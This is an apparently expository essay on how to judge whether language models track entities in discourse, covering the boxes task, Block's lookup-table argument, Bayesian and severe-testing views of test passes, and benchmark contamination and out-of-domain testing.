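According to Tang, Zhao and colleagues, the model handles an object added to a box much as it handles the opening description. It links the object to the box's number and later finds the object by its position in the text. For removal, the model uses the mark described earlier, which makes an object's name less likely everywhere.

The researchers compared how strongly the model favored each object with and without a sentence that removed something. The sentence made the model favor the removed object less relative to the others, even when it concerned a box that the question was not about. To find out where the model stores this information, the researchers erased the signal for "removed" from its internal states. Erasing it at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box's number had no effect.

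The model also recorded which box the object had left, but that signal faded as more operations followed. The researchers think this may be why models do better when they write out intermediate steps, since each step covers a shorter stretch of text.

In the original boxes task, each object exists only once, so removing it everywhere gives the right answer. The researchers wrote three new kinds of item, with 300 examples of each, in which removing the object everywhere gives the wrong answer. The failure rate is the share of examples in which the model wrongly left the object out.

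| New kind of item | Example | Right answer includes | Failure rate, Code Llama 13B | Failure rate, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | the hat | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| The same object in two boxes | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | the pill | 0.56 | 0.27 |
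| An object that returns | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | the peach | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The items with two pills are probably the fairest. A person told to remove the hat from a box that never held it might assume the speaker had named the wrong box, and take the hat away. Nobody tested people on these items, so it is unclear how many of the failures human readers would share.

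Code Llama 13B also often leaves out objects on ordinary items, so its failure rates alone don't prove that suppression is the cause. Better evidence comes from erasing the signal in the examples where the models had failed. In the smaller model, this restored the missing object in 66% of the failed wrong-box items and 73% of the failed two-pill items. In the larger model, it did so in 59% and 74%. For returning objects, it worked in only 24% of the smaller model's failures. Those items also require putting the removal and the return in the right order, which erasing the signal doesn't help with. The larger model mostly doesn't have this problem, so at least part of the weakness disappears with size or training.

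These experiments are also limited evidence of how models differ from people. Nobody has shown that people update all seven boxes as they read. Someone with the text in front of them would probably wait for the question, then go back and trace the box it asks about, much as the models do. The contrast with a situation model should be clearer in stories, but Drożdż and Heilbron did not look inside their models, and they say it remains open whether the mechanisms found in the boxes task also operate in stories.

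### Must a model work as people do?

Some philosophers would say that a model has the same ability as people if it gives the same answers on every text, even if it produces them differently. Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that if a Martian or a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could say it knew the language as rightly as we say this of a human speaker, however different its inner workings. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) likewise argues that intelligence is not a particular mechanism, since systems with different mechanisms can be equally intelligent.

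The best-known argument against this view comes from Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation:

1. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large enough team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies make sense.
2. The team stores the list in the machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types out the next line.
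3. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list. If he is right, sensible behavior is not enough for intelligence, and how the behavior comes about also matters.

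Block considers the objection that the machine couldn't exist. With 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in an hour, there would be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the claim under attack is about what intelligence is, so a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument for a different reason, holding that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

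The objection about size doesn't apply to a small test suite. The 2022 suite has 512 comparisons, so a table with 512 entries would get a perfect score. That table would fail on any new sentence, so new items matter much more for a suite than for Block's argument. The models in the story experiments were evidently not using such a table, since they kept track of invented objects such as a "pothlard". *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues more generally that language models are not lookup tables.

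Block thinks a machine can be intelligent without working as people do. If we met Martians who talked, traded and wrote journal articles as we do, and then found that their minds worked differently, he says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing an answer, such as replaying somebody else's. Collecting information about a box when the question arrives isn't replaying a stored answer, so the argument gives no reason to discount it.

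Suppressing a removed object everywhere is a more serious defect, but it shows up in the model's answers. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) admits that a suitable lookup table could pass some behavioral tests, but defends their use because researchers can design them to reveal inner processes. The two pills are a test of this kind. So when we assess claims about tracking entities, we can reasonably ask whether a model's method goes wrong on texts that people handle easily, without asking whether the method is the human one.

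A language model meant to explain how people read has to do more than match their answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) separates functional models, which match people's output, from structural ones, whose inner processes also correspond to people's, and places most current AI systems in the functional group. A functional model can help predict what readers will do, but its success doesn't show why they do it.

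### People also read shallowly

Comparisons with people can set too high a standard, because human readers don't always build a full picture of a text either. In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) argued that people often settle for an interpretation that is good enough. Their evidence came from sentences that people misunderstand, including passives and sentences that mislead at first. Someone who reads "When the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle" may realize that the vet took off the muzzle but still believe that the dog scratched the vet.

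*Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004) suggests that readers also don't always register the full meaning of each word, and that they register more detail when the sentence puts the word in focus. In its experiments, people saw a short text twice and tried to spot a word that had changed.

Using a shortcut therefore doesn't by itself make a model unlike people, but the model may use a different shortcut than they do. People's attention follows what the sentence emphasizes, while the models in the boxes experiments sorted objects by box only when a question called for it. A model can wait for the question because it still has every word of the text available. A listener, or a reader who can't turn back, has to keep something in mind before knowing what the question will be.

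Memory limits also mean that people do worse when they have more to remember, but the largest models tested on the short stories did not. Drożdż and Heilbron found that each step up in complexity cut the odds of a correct human answer by about a third. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the limit seems to be how many things people can follow at once. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters also had more trouble with the complex stories. On these stories it is closer to people than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, although the Llama model is much better at the task.

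## How much a pass counts as evidence

A high score on a discourse suite can make it more probable that a model tracks entities as people do, without proving it. Philosophers have argued about a similar case, the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile most philosophers' view that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence with the sense that a machine that passed would be hard to dismiss. The two are compatible in probability theory, because a result can be strong evidence without being proof.

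### Odds before and after a test

Let A stand for "the model has the ability". Bayes' rule gives the probability of A after a pass:

P(A | pass) = P(pass | A) · P(A) / P(pass)

The same rule gives the probability of "not A". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(pass) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(A | pass) / P(not A | pass) = [P(pass | A) / P(pass | not A)] × [P(A) / P(not A)]

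The last factor is the prior odds, which are the odds before the test that the model has the ability. The factor in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a pass is if the model has the ability than if it lacks it. Multiplying them gives the odds after the pass. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) uses the same equation for another hypothesis, that a model is contaminated, meaning its training data contained the test items or similar examples.

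If a pass were necessary for the ability, P(pass | A) would be 1, and if it were sufficient, P(pass | not A) would be 0. The likelihood ratio also applies when these probabilities fall between 0 and 1.

### A suite with 16 items

Suppose that a suite has 16 items with two choices each, as many as Schuster and Linzen used for each contrast in Experiment 1, and that 14 right answers count as a pass. Assume, for illustration, that a model with the ability gets each item right with probability 0.95. A model that gets each item right with probability p passes with probability

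P(pass) = p¹⁶ + 16p¹⁵(1 − p) + 120p¹⁴(1 − p)²

The terms are the chances of getting 16, 15 and 14 items right. The factors 16 and 120 are the numbers of ways to get one item wrong and two items wrong. For the model with the ability, the sum is 0.440 + 0.371 + 0.146 = 0.957.

A model without the ability might guess, or it might use a shortcut that is right 80% of the time. Or its developers might have fine-tuned it on similar examples until it also got 95% right, without giving it the ability. The table compares each of these models with one that has the ability. The last column assumes even prior odds, so the probability that a model has the ability after a pass is the likelihood ratio divided by one plus the ratio.

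| The alternative | Its chance of a pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses (50% right) | 0.0021 | 458 | 0.998 |
| Uses a shortcut (80% right) | 0.352 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned on similar examples (95% right) | 0.957 | 1 | 0.5 |

A pass is almost conclusive evidence if the only alternative is that the model guessed, but it is no evidence at all if the alternative is that the model was fine-tuned on similar examples. The score and the test are the same in both cases.

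Reporting only that a model passed also leaves out its score, which affects how strong the evidence is. A model with the ability is about 15.6 times as likely as the shortcut model to get all 16 items right, and 3.3 times as likely to get exactly 15. But the shortcut model is more likely to get exactly 14 (0.211) than the model with the ability (0.146), so a score of 14 counts slightly against the ability even though it is a pass.

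A failure can be stronger evidence than a pass. The model with the ability fails 4.3% of the time and the shortcut model fails 64.8% of the time, so a failure divides the odds that the tested model has the ability by about 15, while a pass multiplies them by only 2.7.

In practice, nobody knows which alternative is true, so P(pass | not A) is an average over all of them, weighted by how probable each is for a model that lacks the ability. Suppose such a model is 90% likely to be a guesser and 10% likely to be the fine-tuned model. The chance that it passes is then 0.9 × 0.0021 + 0.1 × 0.957 ≈ 0.098, and the likelihood ratio falls from 458 to 9.8. If a share w of the models without the ability would pass as often as those with it, the ratio cannot be higher than 1/w, however many items the test has.

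*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines, because machines' training data include many similar tests. This amounts to giving every such test a likelihood ratio of 1. That is too sweeping, since the ratio depends on whether the similar material is enough for a machine to pass that particular test.

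### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the items are independent and that the success rates are known. But items often share a template, such as "X owns a ... but doesn't own a ...", and a model that handles one item from a template will probably handle the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that if the results within each group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation.

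Suppose the 16 items come from four templates and a model gets the items from each template either all right or all wrong. It must now get all four templates right to pass. A guesser does this with probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.063, about 30 times as often as before. The model with the ability passes with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815, so the ratio against guessing falls from 458 to 13, and the ratio against the shortcut model falls from 2.7 to 2.0.

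Most groups of items are only partly correlated. Survey statisticians measure the effect with the design effect, a formula from Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, also cites:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. The 512 comparisons in Experiment 2 of the 2022 suite come from 16 base contexts with 32 comparisons each. If ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be 4.1, and the 512 comparisons would be as informative as about 125 independent ones.

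The correlation can also be negative, which makes a lucky pass less likely. In the 2022 suite, for example, a model that always favors "shirt" gets exactly half of each set right, so it can never pass.

The success rates are also uncertain. If the shortcut were right 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 9.6, and at 90% it would be 1.2. Nor do 16 items pin down a model's rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper about error bars for small test sets, show that the usual formula for the standard error,

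SE = √(θ(1 − θ) / N),

where θ is the share of right answers and N the number of items, gives error bars that are too narrow on small tests. For a perfect score, it gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty left.

One of the methods they recommend treats every success rate as equally probable before the test. It gives a score of 14 out of 16 a 95% interval of about 64% to 96% for the true rate. This interval excludes the rate expected from guessing, but includes both the 80% expected from the shortcut and the 95% expected from a model with the ability. Even a perfect score gives an interval that starts at about 80%.

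More items help separate these two. If the suite had 160 independent items and a pass mark of 140, the shortcut model would pass less than 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio would rise from 2.7 to about 114, but the ratio for the fine-tuned model would still be 1.

### Severe tests

Mayo (2025), a philosopher of statistics, reaches a similar conclusion in *Severe Testing* without using prior odds. In Mayo's account, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. A test that meets the second requirement is severe.

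The example suite tests the claim "this model has the ability" severely against guessing, since a guesser would fail with probability 0.998. A model using the shortcut would fail with probability only 0.65, and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.04. The fine-tuned model closely fits an earlier formulation in *Statistical science and philosophy of science* (2014), that researchers don't take evidence seriously if they were bound to find agreement with a claim even if it was false.

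*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), a paper against giving language models human psychological tests, describes a test with very little severity. Some researchers have given models personality questionnaires with answers from 1 to 5 and found that their average scores resemble people's. Human averages are close to the middle of the scale (2.89 to 3.66 in one sample), and because the questionnaires score some questions in reverse, a model that gave the same answer to every question would also land near the middle. The test therefore never put the claim that the model has a human-like personality in what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "grave danger" of being refuted.

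Mayo mainly criticizes reading the strength of evidence directly from a likelihood ratio. On a common scale adapted from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a ratio above 100 is "extreme" evidence and a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal". By this scale, the pass in the example is extreme evidence when the alternative is guessing and anecdotal when the alternative is the shortcut. Mayo objects that a claim can look very well supported only because its rival is so bad. For example, one white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the likelihood ratio favoring "90% of swans are white" is infinite, although one swan hardly tests whether the figure is 90%.

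Defenders of these ratios have replied that researchers can also require a low probability of misleading evidence if the rival is true. Mayo answers that the probability must be low if the claim is *false*, whichever way it is false. Her requirement is more useful for a discourse suite, because no one seriously thinks a modern language model guesses at random. It is also harder to meet, since no one can list every way a model might lack the ability.

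Mayo's solution is to rule out the alternatives one at a time. In her example, astronomers testing Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight found a larger deflection than Newton's theory allowed. Physicists proposed many explanations that would save Newton's theory, and others refuted each one separately. Schuster and Linzen did something similar on a small scale by designing Experiment 2 to exclude the negation shortcut. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the idea to algorithms that predict human traits, with a procedure designed to catch those that do not predict the intended trait.

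Severity also depends on how researchers arrived at a result. Suppose a researcher tries ten wordings of the instructions and reports only one that produced a pass. If the runs are independent, the shortcut model will pass at least once with probability 0.987, so finding a pass is almost no evidence against it. Someone who saw only the reported run would still calculate a ratio of 2.7. A Bayesian can correctly reply that the evidence is all ten results, but this works only if the researcher reports them. The two camps still disagree about researchers who report everything but keep collecting data until the result looks good.

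### The same score from a person and from a model

The same score can justify more confidence in a person's ability than in a model's, because the prior odds differ. Suppose that 99 in 100 adult readers have the ability being tested, and that a researcher thinks a particular model has a one in ten chance of having it. The table shows the probability that each has the ability after the 16-item suite, if the only alternative is the 80% shortcut.

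| | Prior odds | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult reader | 99 to 1 | 0.996 | 0.87 |
| Model | 1 to 9 | 0.23 | 0.007 |

The reader who fails is still much more likely to have the ability than the model that passes. The prior odds are invented, but most people would reason similarly and blame a reader's bad score on tiredness.

Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, explains why we can be so confident about other people's minds. My doing something for a certain reason is not, by itself, evidence that you do it for the same reason, just as my owning a purple bow tie is not evidence that you own one. The inference needs background assumptions, and common ancestry can supply one. When two related creatures have inherited the same behavior, evolution had to produce its mechanism only once if they share the mechanism, but at least twice if they don't,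 so the simpler account is that they share it.

A language model has no ancestor in common with its users, so the argument from common ancestry gives no evidence either way about whether it answers as they do. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, still recommends starting with a strong presumption that a model lacks the ability to reason about other people's mental states, partly because people are quick to see minds where there are none, as they see faces in clouds.

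Under the presumption, a test can be valid for children and doubtful for machines. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) illustrate this with the mirror test in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. A child who sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead is taken to recognize itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but the test would still be valid for children.

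*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) adds that people who hear that a model can "reason" tend to assume it has related abilities, as they would for a person. A person who can track entities through 16 short sentences can usually track them through a novel too, but we need separate evidence that a model can.

Critics see a bias against machines in this presumption. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that psychologists studying people allow for both undeserved successes and undeserved failures. A student may pass an exam by cheating, or know the material and fail from nerves. They argue that researchers who study language models almost always allow only for undeserved successes. *Language Models as Models of Language* discusses a related bias called "anthropofabulation",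 in which researchers expect near-perfect scores from models while ignoring people's mistakes. The table above does seem to fit this pattern, with the reader's failure excused and the model's success discounted.

Unequal priors can be fair, because they can reflect real differences in what we know. A prior becomes a prejudice if no result could change it, but a pass with a likelihood ratio of 458 would raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.98. Sober notes that a rule against crediting animals with higher mental abilities reduces one kind of error, but that this is not enough to justify the rule, because wrongly denying an ability is also an error. The same applies to a strong presumption against models.

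The possibility that a model has trained on similar examples makes a pass more likely *without* the ability, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio. Lowering the prior odds for the same reason would count it twice. Mayo makes a parallel point that when researchers search their data for a striking result, the problem is the test's poor capacity to find errors, not how believable the claim was. Likewise, the robot's pass is worthless as evidence because the robot was certain to pass, whatever anyone thought of robots beforehand.

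The calculation must also allow for obstacles that affect only the model, because the example assumes that a person and a model with the ability would both get 95% right. Sühr and colleagues describe the general condition, measurement invariance, which requires test-takers with the same level of a trait to have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If an awkward format reduced the rate to 85% for models with the ability, they would pass only 56% of the time. A pass would then be 1.6 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one using the shortcut, and a failure would reduce the odds that the model has the ability by only about a third, instead of dividing them by 15.

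## Similar examples and out-of-domain tests

In the 16-item calculation, the model fine-tuned on similar examples passed as often as the model with the ability, so a pass was no evidence of the ability. Real cases are usually less extreme, and how much a pass shows depends on how closely the training examples resembled the test items. Schuster and Linzen did not define "similar examples" or "out-of-domain evaluations" in their warning.

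A similar example is a training example close enough to a test item that learning it helps the model answer the item. An out-of-domain evaluation tests a model on items that differ from all of its training data in ways the tester specifies. Both are matters of degree, because an example can help a lot or a little and can resemble a test item in some ways but not others.

### Degrees of similarity

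The table gives a training example at each degree of similarity to one item from the 2022 suite. The item is "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", and the right continuation is "The dog follows him wherever he goes".

| Degree | Training example | What a later pass on the item would still show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat. The dog follows him wherever he goes. | The model remembers the text. |
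| Paraphrase | John has a dog but no cat. Wherever he goes, the dog comes too. | It recognizes the same facts in slightly different words. |
| Semantic duplicate | John's sister told him to get a cat. He never did, but he came home from the shelter with a dog, and now the dog trots behind him all day. | It can carry an answer over from a passage with a different form. |
| Same template, new words | Sue owns a parrot but she doesn't own a rabbit. The parrot follows her wherever she goes. | It can fit new nouns into a pattern it has practiced. |
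| Same task, another form | Ann managed to find a lamp but failed to find a rug. Which of the two can she take home? The lamp. | It can apply a rule to a new kind of sentence, although the training may have taught it the rule. |

Training on an exact copy of this one item could even hurt the model on other items. If it had only learned to continue with the dog, it would also do so after "John doesn't own a dog but he owns a cat" and fail the strict score, which requires the right answer in all four orders. A model that has memorized the whole suite could still pass the strict score.

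The degrees are not a strict ranking, because the sentence about Sue shares more words with the test item than the story about the shelter does but describes different facts. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training example as a semantic duplicate if it shares the logical structure of a test item, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. By that definition, the sentence about Sue would count too. Separating the two is still useful, because a search for the frame "owns a ... but doesn't own a ..." would find the sentence about Sue and miss the story about the shelter.

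Schuster and Linzen cannot have meant to exclude every example of the same task, since ordinary English is full of them. "I have a brother but no sister. My brother lives in Leeds" is one, and people presumably learn from such sentences too. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) suggest that earlier access to material becomes contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability. A thousand sentences built like the test items might do this, because a model could learn their pattern without learning what negation does in general, but an occasional sentence about a brother in a novel does not.

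### How similar examples reach a model

Schuster and Linzen named fine-tuning in their warning, and it is also one of the easiest routes to check because someone chose the examples.

| Route | How it happens | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A researcher trains a model on boxes scenarios and tests it on others. | Whoever chose the examples |
| Training a probe | A classifier learns to read a model's internal states from texts like those in the test. | Whoever trained the probe |
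| Examples in the prompt | The model sees solved items before the question. | Anyone who reads the prompt |
| Pretraining | A web crawl collects a published suite. | The developer, or anyone if the data is open |
| Earlier tests through an API | A company keeps the items it receives and trains later models on them. | The company |
| Lookup during the test | A model with web access finds the suite and its answers. | Anyone with a full record of the run |

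Training a probe on texts similar to the test texts can inflate the score, which is easy to overlook because the probe leaves the language model unchanged. Schuster and Linzen pointed out that the 2021 texts about beakers and games came from crowdworkers or from a program that generates games, and were built less systematically than their own items. The probe could therefore have learned accidental regularities shared by its training and test texts.

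Examples in a prompt can also distort later tests. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, note that researchers publish their prompts in papers and online and then reuse one another's. A later model may have seen the same solved examples many times in pretraining, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it would respond to new ones.

Items from the 2022 suite could end up in a model's pretraining data, because the suite is public on GitHub and the paper includes the item about John's dog and all four orders of the shirt and the hat. The effect of training on the paper is hard to predict, because it also includes the wrong continuations, such as "The cat follows him wherever he goes", each marked with a hash sign. Training on a list of only the right answers would be more likely to raise the score.

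OpenAI may also have received the suite directly, because Schuster and Linzen had tested GPT-3 through its API by 2022. Jacovi and colleagues treat test data as compromised as soon as someone sends it to a company that might train on it. According to them, OpenAI began to guarantee in March 2023 that it would not train on data from certain API calls. The guarantee did not cover data sent earlier, so it would not have protected Schuster and Linzen's items. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained on those items.

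Jacovi and colleagues also regard a model as contaminated if it learned from a contaminated model's output or reuses that model's weights. A developer's model can therefore be exposed to parts of a test suite through another model, even if the developer keeps the suite out of its own training data.

Looking up answers during a test can affect the results if a researcher puts the items as questions to a system that can search the web, but not if the researcher only reads the model's probabilities, as Schuster and Linzen did. Angulo and colleagues point out that benchmark creators can't rule out lookup in advance, because it depends on what a particular model does in a particular run.

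### Out of which domain?

The phrase "out of domain" is incomplete unless the writer states which training data the test items differ from, and how. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* and found no precise definition of a domain. Researchers mostly use the word for collections of texts that differ in topic or style, such as telephone calls and government documents. A discourse suite can also differ from training data in other ways.

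| Respect | If the model was trained on "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat" | Type of generalization in Hupkes and colleagues' taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Sue owns a parrot but she doesn't own a rabbit. | Closest to robustness, if the model might have tied its answers to particular nouns |
| Sentence frame | There is a dog at John's house, though no cat. | Structural |
| Construction | John managed to find a dog but failed to find a cat. | Structural, or compositional if the model must combine known parts in a new way |
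| Genre | A page of a novel in which John's dog appears and a cat does not | Domain |
| Language | The same sentence in Dutch | Across languages |

The taxonomy's sixth type, generalization across tasks, would apply if the model had learned from questions and answers and the test measured the probabilities of continuations.

Hupkes and colleagues describe the difference between training and test data with probabilities. If x is an input and y the right output for it, then

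p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur, and p(y | x) describes the task. In a covariate shift, only p(x) changes. A discourse suite usually needs this kind of shift, with new sentences but the same rule for what each one introduces. Changing the language is riskier because the rule might change too. Languages differ in how they introduce things, and some have no word for "a".

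If neither factor changes, the test is not out of domain at all. The usual way to get such a test is to split one dataset at random, and the 2022 suite shows how little a random split can separate. Suppose that a researcher fine-tunes a model on 256 randomly chosen items from the suite and tests it on the other 256. Each test item belongs to a set of four that contain the same words in different orders. The chance that all three of its relatives also landed in the test half is

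(255/511) × (254/510) × (253/509) ≈ 0.12,

so about 88% of the test items would have at least one reordering in the training data.

A careful split would keep whole groups together. The suite has eight items per contrast for each of the 16 base contexts. A researcher could fine-tune on three contrasts from eight base contexts (192 items) and test on the fourth contrast from the other eight contexts (64 items). The test would then have new base contexts and a new construction, but the genre, language and general sentence layout would be the same.

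Tasks that use similar text can differ greatly in difficulty. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023) compares two tasks that use posts from a question-and-answer website. One asks whether a post came from a forum on bicycles or one on theoretical computer science. The other, which is much harder, asks whether the author posted it before or after noon. The paper reports that similarity between test sets and pretraining data did not predict scores, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters, so this may not hold for larger ones. It also reports that different measures of similarity did not correlate significantly with one another, so calling a test "dissimilar" is ambiguous unless the researcher names the measure, whatever the model's size.

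### Kim and Schuster's requirements

Kim and Schuster set out four requirements for a test of entity tracking before they built the boxes task:

1. The states of the entities should not follow patterns that are likely to be common in pretraining text.
2. No single word or phrase should give away an entity's state without the earlier text.
3. If the model sees any examples, whether in a prompt or in training, they should share few words with the test items.
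4. The model should not be able to solve a test item by taking an example it has seen and filling in new names.

The boxes task meets the first two requirements because it uses random objects and has no operation that empties a box. The other two requirements concern similar examples, and Kim and Schuster met them with a check and a rewording.

For the check, they gave each scenario's opening description a signature that lists the number of objects in each box. In the earlier example, Box 0 held one object, Box 1 held two, and so on, so the signature is 1211211. They then made sure that no opening description in the test data was the same as one in the training data apart from the object names. A model therefore could not answer by recalling a training scenario and replacing "the car" with "the bell". The check covers only the opening description, and the operations that follow were random.

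To test rewording, Kim and Schuster wrote two versions of every sentence. For example, "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3" in one version becomes "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C" in the other. The two versions share no words except "the" and "into". When they gave solved examples in one version to GPT-3.5 and tested it in the other, its accuracy dropped only slightly on boxes that more than two operations had changed, so it was evidently not copying the wording of the examples.

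Kim and Schuster also fine-tuned T5 on several kinds of data that differed from the test data in specified ways. With the same format in training and test, accuracy was nearly perfect. When the training data used a separate list of rarer objects, such as a pomelo, accuracy fell only a little. A model trained on at most two operations per scenario still got more than 45% of longer scenarios right. Different wording in training and test lowered accuracy much further, though it stayed above the guessing baseline. With both different wording and longer sequences, the model no longer beat the baseline. All of these tests were out of domain in some respect, and reporting only one would have given a very different impression of the method. Kim and Schuster left open whether T5 had learned anything that would carry over to more natural texts.

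### Invented words

Researchers can ensure that a test uses new words by inventing them, as Drożdż and Heilbron did with the "pothlard". Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) built a whole discourse test this way in *WUGNECTIVES*, with 8,880 items about words such as "because" and "although". In one item, Lucy prefers feps to geks even though she hates leafy vegetables, and the model must decide whether feps are leafy vegetables. The answer is yes, and knowledge about vegetables doesn't help the model find it. The researchers swapped the invented words between items so that a bias toward "feps" would not raise a model's score.

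Researchers tested 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences with invented words, then repeated part of the test with real words, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Accuracy was higher with real words and generally increased with model size, but size made no clear difference with invented words. A model can answer that mangos are fruits without reading the sentence, so a researcher who had used only real words might have concluded that larger models understood "because" better.

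A model can still use other shortcuts when the test items contain invented words. Some items ask which of two festivals with invented names started first. When the sentence links them with a word such as "then" or "afterwards", the one that started earlier is usually named first. On this group of items, always picking the first name gives the right answer 92.5% of the time.

Invented words may not be entirely new to the models. Brubaker and colleagues acknowledge that a model breaks an invented word into pieces already in its vocabulary. "Wug" comes from a 1958 study of children, and linguists have used it ever since, so it surely occurs in pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues point out that without access to that data, nobody can tell whether a word is new to the model. For the 2022 suite, an item like "John owns a fep but he doesn't own a gek" would remove any help from what the model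 learned about dogs and cats, but the sentence frame would be as familiar as before.

### Control benchmarks

Besides changing the items, evaluators can check whether a gain is general by adding a control benchmark, which tests the same ability but is built differently. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting one next to each main benchmark. If training raises the score on the main benchmark but not on the control, the gain is probably a shallow generalization, meaning that it extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

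The method depends on the choice of control, and the researchers acknowledge faults in their own. As the control for a benchmark of reasoning about stories, they used a set of detective puzzles on which their model scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%. These puzzles were so hard for the model that a real improvement in its reasoning might not have raised its score. As the control for a benchmark of logic puzzles, they used science questions, which test something else. They therefore call the unchanged control scores only weak evidence that the gains did not transfer, and advise choosing a control on which the model already scores well above chance.

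A control for the 2022 suite is hard to find. LIEDER's sentences are so similar to the suite's that training on one could easily raise the score on both. The boxes task differs enough in form, but its score could stay flat even if the model got better at recognizing what a sentence introduces. A better control might use passages from novels and letters in which a negation or a "failed to" determines whether something exists, with questions that people have also answered.

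The comparison also needs a score from before the training. A researcher with only the finished model has one score on each test, and the scores may differ because one test is harder. Human scores on both tests would help separate their difficulty from the effect of training.

### Keeping the items out of training data

Test builders can also try to prevent contamination. Kim and Schuster released the boxes data and the models' answers in password-protected ZIP files and asked users not to put the uncompressed files in any repository. Jacovi and colleagues recommend password protection for all test data. The password can be public, because it is meant to stop automatic crawlers, not people who want to cheat. Ordinary compression is not enough, since some crawlers unpack files. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest a license that forbids altered copies, to keep people from republishing the items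 in plain text.

A common alternative is to publish the questions and keep the answers on a server that returns only a score. This does little to hide the answers to a discourse suite, because anyone who reads the question about John's pets can answer it. The server is also expensive to maintain.

Keeping the whole test private is a stronger safeguard but still an incomplete one. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by the safeguard it gets past, and argue that a private test set stops only direct leakage, in which the items themselves reach the training data, even if paraphrased or translated. A private test set doesn't help if the model has trained on the items' source material, which for a discourse suite would include Karttunen's own examples and any textbook that repeats them. It also doesn't help if the model has trained on many items with the same template, which they call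 distributional contamination.

Another option is to test a model on items written after its training ended, which cannot have been in its training data, though they could be in the next model's. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest refreshing benchmarks continuously or drawing items at random from a growing pool. That is easy for the boxes task, where a program writes the scenarios, but much harder for the 2022 suite, which uses handwritten sentences judged by people. A program could put new nouns into the suite's sentence templates in seconds, but the templates themselves would still be old.

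### When the training data is secret

All of this assumes that someone can compare the test with the training data. For most widely used models, only the developer can. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the developer can certify that a closed model was not trained on a given test, and that methods for detecting such training from the model's behavior often miss cases. They recommend presuming contamination whenever it could have occurred. When the training data is open, others can search it for test examples, but the usual filters catch few semantic duplicates.

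Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers assume that the test data differs from the training data without checking. They found that such studies had become more common and attributed this to the growth of huge, often secret, training sets. By this definition, the 2022 experiments also relied on an assumed shift, since Schuster and Linzen did not compare their items with the training data of GPT-2 or GPT-3. Because the suite was new, it was reasonable to assume that the training data contained no exact copies of the items, but less safe to assume that it contained no sentences with the same frames.

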